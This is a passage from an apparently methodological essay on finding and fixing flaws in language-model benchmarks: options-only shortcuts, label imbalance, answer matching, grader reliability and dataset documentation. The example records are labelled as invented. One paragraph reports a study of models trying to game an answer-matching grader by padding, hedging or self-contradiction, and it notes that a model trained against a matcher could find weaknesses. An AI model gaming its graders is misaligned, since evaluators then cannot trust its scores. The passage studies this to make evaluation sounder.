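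The increase could come from the number of options alone, even if the machine-written options were individually no worse. If a question with three options marked wrong has a 10% chance of containing one that is actually correct, a question with nine such options has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). The questions are faulty either way, and models lose points on them unfairly.

Adding more answer options did not stop a model from beating chance without the question either. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the options alone, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, about four times the chance level. On MMLU they got 39%, where guessing gives 25%.

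GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag, was more successful in meeting its aims. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of uneven length fell from 52% to 43%. However, the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. Because GoldenSwag is a subset, this increase is probably due to which questions the filter kept, not to new mistakes in the text.

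Balepur and colleagues also gave three language models faulty TruthfulQA questions with a list of the errors, and asked for corrected versions:

| Model | Two or more errors, before and after | No errors after | At least one new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% to 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% to 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% to 68% | 26% | 62% |

Some of the new errors may be false alarms, since BenchMarker's judges agree only moderately with people. Even so, a team that uses a model to rewrite items should repeat the whole audit afterwards, including the checks the old version passed.

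### Adding items

Adding items can correct an imbalance without discarding good questions. In the invented benchmark, 65 of the 100 sentences with "not" are false. Adding 30 true sentences with "not" brings the false share to 65 of 130, or half, and adding 30 false sentences without "not" keeps the labels balanced overall. The original 1,000 items remain, so scores on them can still be compared with older results.

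A larger imbalance takes much more work to fix. In TruthfulQA, "no" occurs in 146 more true answers than false ones, so balancing that word alone would take 146 new pairs with "no" only in the false answer. For example, one new question could be whether bananas are slightly radioactive. They are, so "No" would be the false answer.

The new items may share a style of their own. If all 30 new sentences contain "not until", that phrase becomes a clue to the label "true". The original editors should write the additions under the original instructions, alongside other items that need no balancing. The team should also test whether a classifier can distinguish new items from old.

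### Dropping the answer options

Chandak and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests should drop the options. In their method, answer matching, a model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. The second model doesn't need to solve the problem, so matching is much easier than grading without a reference.

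They first tried this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's pi, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. A small matcher, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference. Multiple-choice results reached 0.26, mostly because models picked correct options for problems they could not solve without seeing the options. People graded the answers for MMLU-Pro and for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other.

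The low figure for multiple choice means only that those scores measure a different ability, not that they are wrong. This matters if people will use the model without answer options, as they usually do. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% without the options, and some models changed places in the ranking.

Answer matching costs no more to run than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are shown options and try them one by one. Its main drawback is that converting an old benchmark loses many questions. More than half were too vague without their options or had several correct answers. The remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics, so conversion is another form of selection. A team writing new questions can avoid this by asking only questions with one short, indisputable answer. Answer matching is also unsuitable for tasks such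 as translation and summarisation, which have too many good answers to list.

The grading method matters too. In a sample from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), requiring an exact match with the reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained the reference reduced wrongful rejections to 19 but passed two wrong answers.

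Language models are more flexible graders, and simple tricks rarely raise the scores they give. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models pad their answers, offer several answers when unsure, or give the right answer and then contradict it. Scores usually fell, except with one small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, which sometimes marked every answer in a group correct. Khatore and colleagues recommend asking the matcher for a verdict of right or wrong instead of a score between 0 and 1. They tested only fixed tricks, so a model trained against a particular matcher might still find a weakness.

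*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that model graders tended to accept an answer that contained the expected information even if the rest had serious faults, while people tended to reject it. Some questions also lost necessary context in the conversion, including three that originally asked which of several statements was incorrect.

A milder change is to keep the options but sometimes replace the right one with "none of the above". Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) this change cut their lead from 12.6 points to 5.3. But they chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, so part of the drop comes from a new bias towards that option.

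*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) argues for improving multiple choice with methods from educational testing rather than abandoning it. This is reasonable when a question needs its options, or when the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can recognise the right answer. The invented benchmark could also ask "In what year did the bridge open?" instead of showing an edited sentence. This would remove every sign of editing, but it would test whether a model can recall a fact rather than notice an error.

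### Keeping the set and reporting the bias

Repairing a benchmark sometimes achieves little. Without seeing the images, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. Brown and colleagues found that training on other MMMU questions barely helped a text-only model, so GPT-4o's success probably came from general knowledge. Removing the 100 questions whose answers were easiest to learn changed the gap between scores with and without images no more than removing questions at random did.

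Keeping the set is also right when the pattern exists in the population, as with the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews. The team should then publish separate scores for items where the clue points to the right answer, items where it points to the wrong one, and items without it. A warning in the paper is not enough, because people copy the overall score into tables without the warning.

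### What to record and publish

Many checks and corrections for a hand-edited benchmark depend on information that only its makers have. Nobody can weight a sample without the inclusion probabilities, or measure edit sensitivity without the text before each edit. The makers should save this information as they work, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

For the dataset as a whole, the team should publish the population, the list it sampled sentences from, and each exclusion rule with the number of sentences removed. The published instructions should include the worked examples, since editors tend to copy those examples. The audit results should include the tests that found nothing, with intervals, so that readers can see how large a clue those tests could have missed.

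The record for each item needs its inclusion probability, its text and label before and after editing, a code for the editor, and the name and version of any model that drafted or suggested wording. The editor codes let other researchers hold out one editor's items at a time. The original text reveals many of the labels, so the team may prefer to share it only on request until the benchmark is retired.

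The team should also publish a random sample of unedited source sentences from the same list as the edited ones. Readers can compare the two sets to see how editing changed the language, and use the unedited sentences to estimate how often a model rejects ordinary true sentences. With 200 unedited sentences and a true rejection rate of 10%, the standard error of that estimate would be about two percentage points.

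Two general templates cover part of this documentation. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, distribution and maintenance, along with legal and ethical questions. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed data statements, which are specific to language data and describe whose language it is and who annotated it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) objects that a datasheet describes a dataset without measuring its quality, and that many authors document their annotators only superficially. A hand-edited benchmark therefore needs audit results and a record of edits as well as a datasheet.

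Benchmark papers often omit even basic facts. Kraft and colleagues found that half of the 30 question-answering papers they read gave no criteria for recruiting annotators. All but one of the benchmarks were entirely in English, but only 12 papers stated the language. Bean and colleagues, who provide a checklist for new benchmarks, report that about half of the 445 papers they reviewed discussed whether the benchmark was valid. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

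*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes papers that test on part of a benchmark without explaining how they chose that part. Readers then can't tell whether two scores differ because of the models or because of the items.

Careful teams can also lose information by accident. Ovcharov published the questions that survived filtering and all the predictions behind the results, but the program did not save how often the model had guessed each question correctly. It also seeded its random number generator differently on each run, so nobody can repeat the selection exactly. Namjoo and colleagues, by contrast, provide a script that rebuilds TruthfulQA-476 from the full benchmark.

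A language model can help write the documentation but can't supply facts that nobody recorded. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025), which describes a system for writing documentation this way, warns that accurate statements can mislead. For example, if a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions about Portuguese, an entry that lists only Portuguese would pass a check against the source.

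### A record for the invented benchmark

Suppose the team rebuilds its benchmark with the changes that earlier sections suggest: a random draw, random assignment of labels, and an edit to every sentence. Its published record might look like this, with all numbers invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To test whether a model can tell true statements from false ones about subjects in the encyclopedia |
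| Population | All 4,000,000 sentences in the encyclopedia on 1 March 2026, each counted once |
| Exclusions | Fragments, quotations and sentences that open with a pronoun: 600,000 sentences (15%), with counts by topic in a separate file |
| Draw | 1,200 sentences at random from the remaining 3,400,000: 1,000 for editing and 200 as controls |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 3,400 for each eligible sentence to enter editing, and zero for excluded sentences |
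| Assignment | A computer chose 500 sentences at random to become false and 500 to stay true, and editors changed the wording of all 1,000 |
| Instructions | Version 3, attached, with a pool of 24 examples, of which each editor saw six at random |
| Editors | E01 to E10, with 100 sentences each, half for each label |
| Models used | E04 and E09 took suggestions from one language model on 60 items, which carry a flag; the team reports that model's score with and without them |
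| Label check | Two judges read every item without seeing its label; the team corrected 38 labels and withdrew 22 items that had no single answer |
| Final set | 978 items: 497 true and 481 false, so always answering "true" scores 50.8% |
| Audit of form | Six surface features: AUC 0.52 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.56) |
| Audit of words | "Not" occurs in 110 items, 64 of them false (z = 1.7); no word passes the corrected threshold |
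| Unedited controls | 200 sentences, scored separately; 24% contain a year, compared with 35% of the edited items |
| Known limits | Editors added years too often; the even mix of labels makes the score a poor guide to proofreading, where most sentences are true |
| Sample item | Before: "The bridge opened in 1932" (true). After: "The bridge did not open until 1948" (false). Editor E07, no model |
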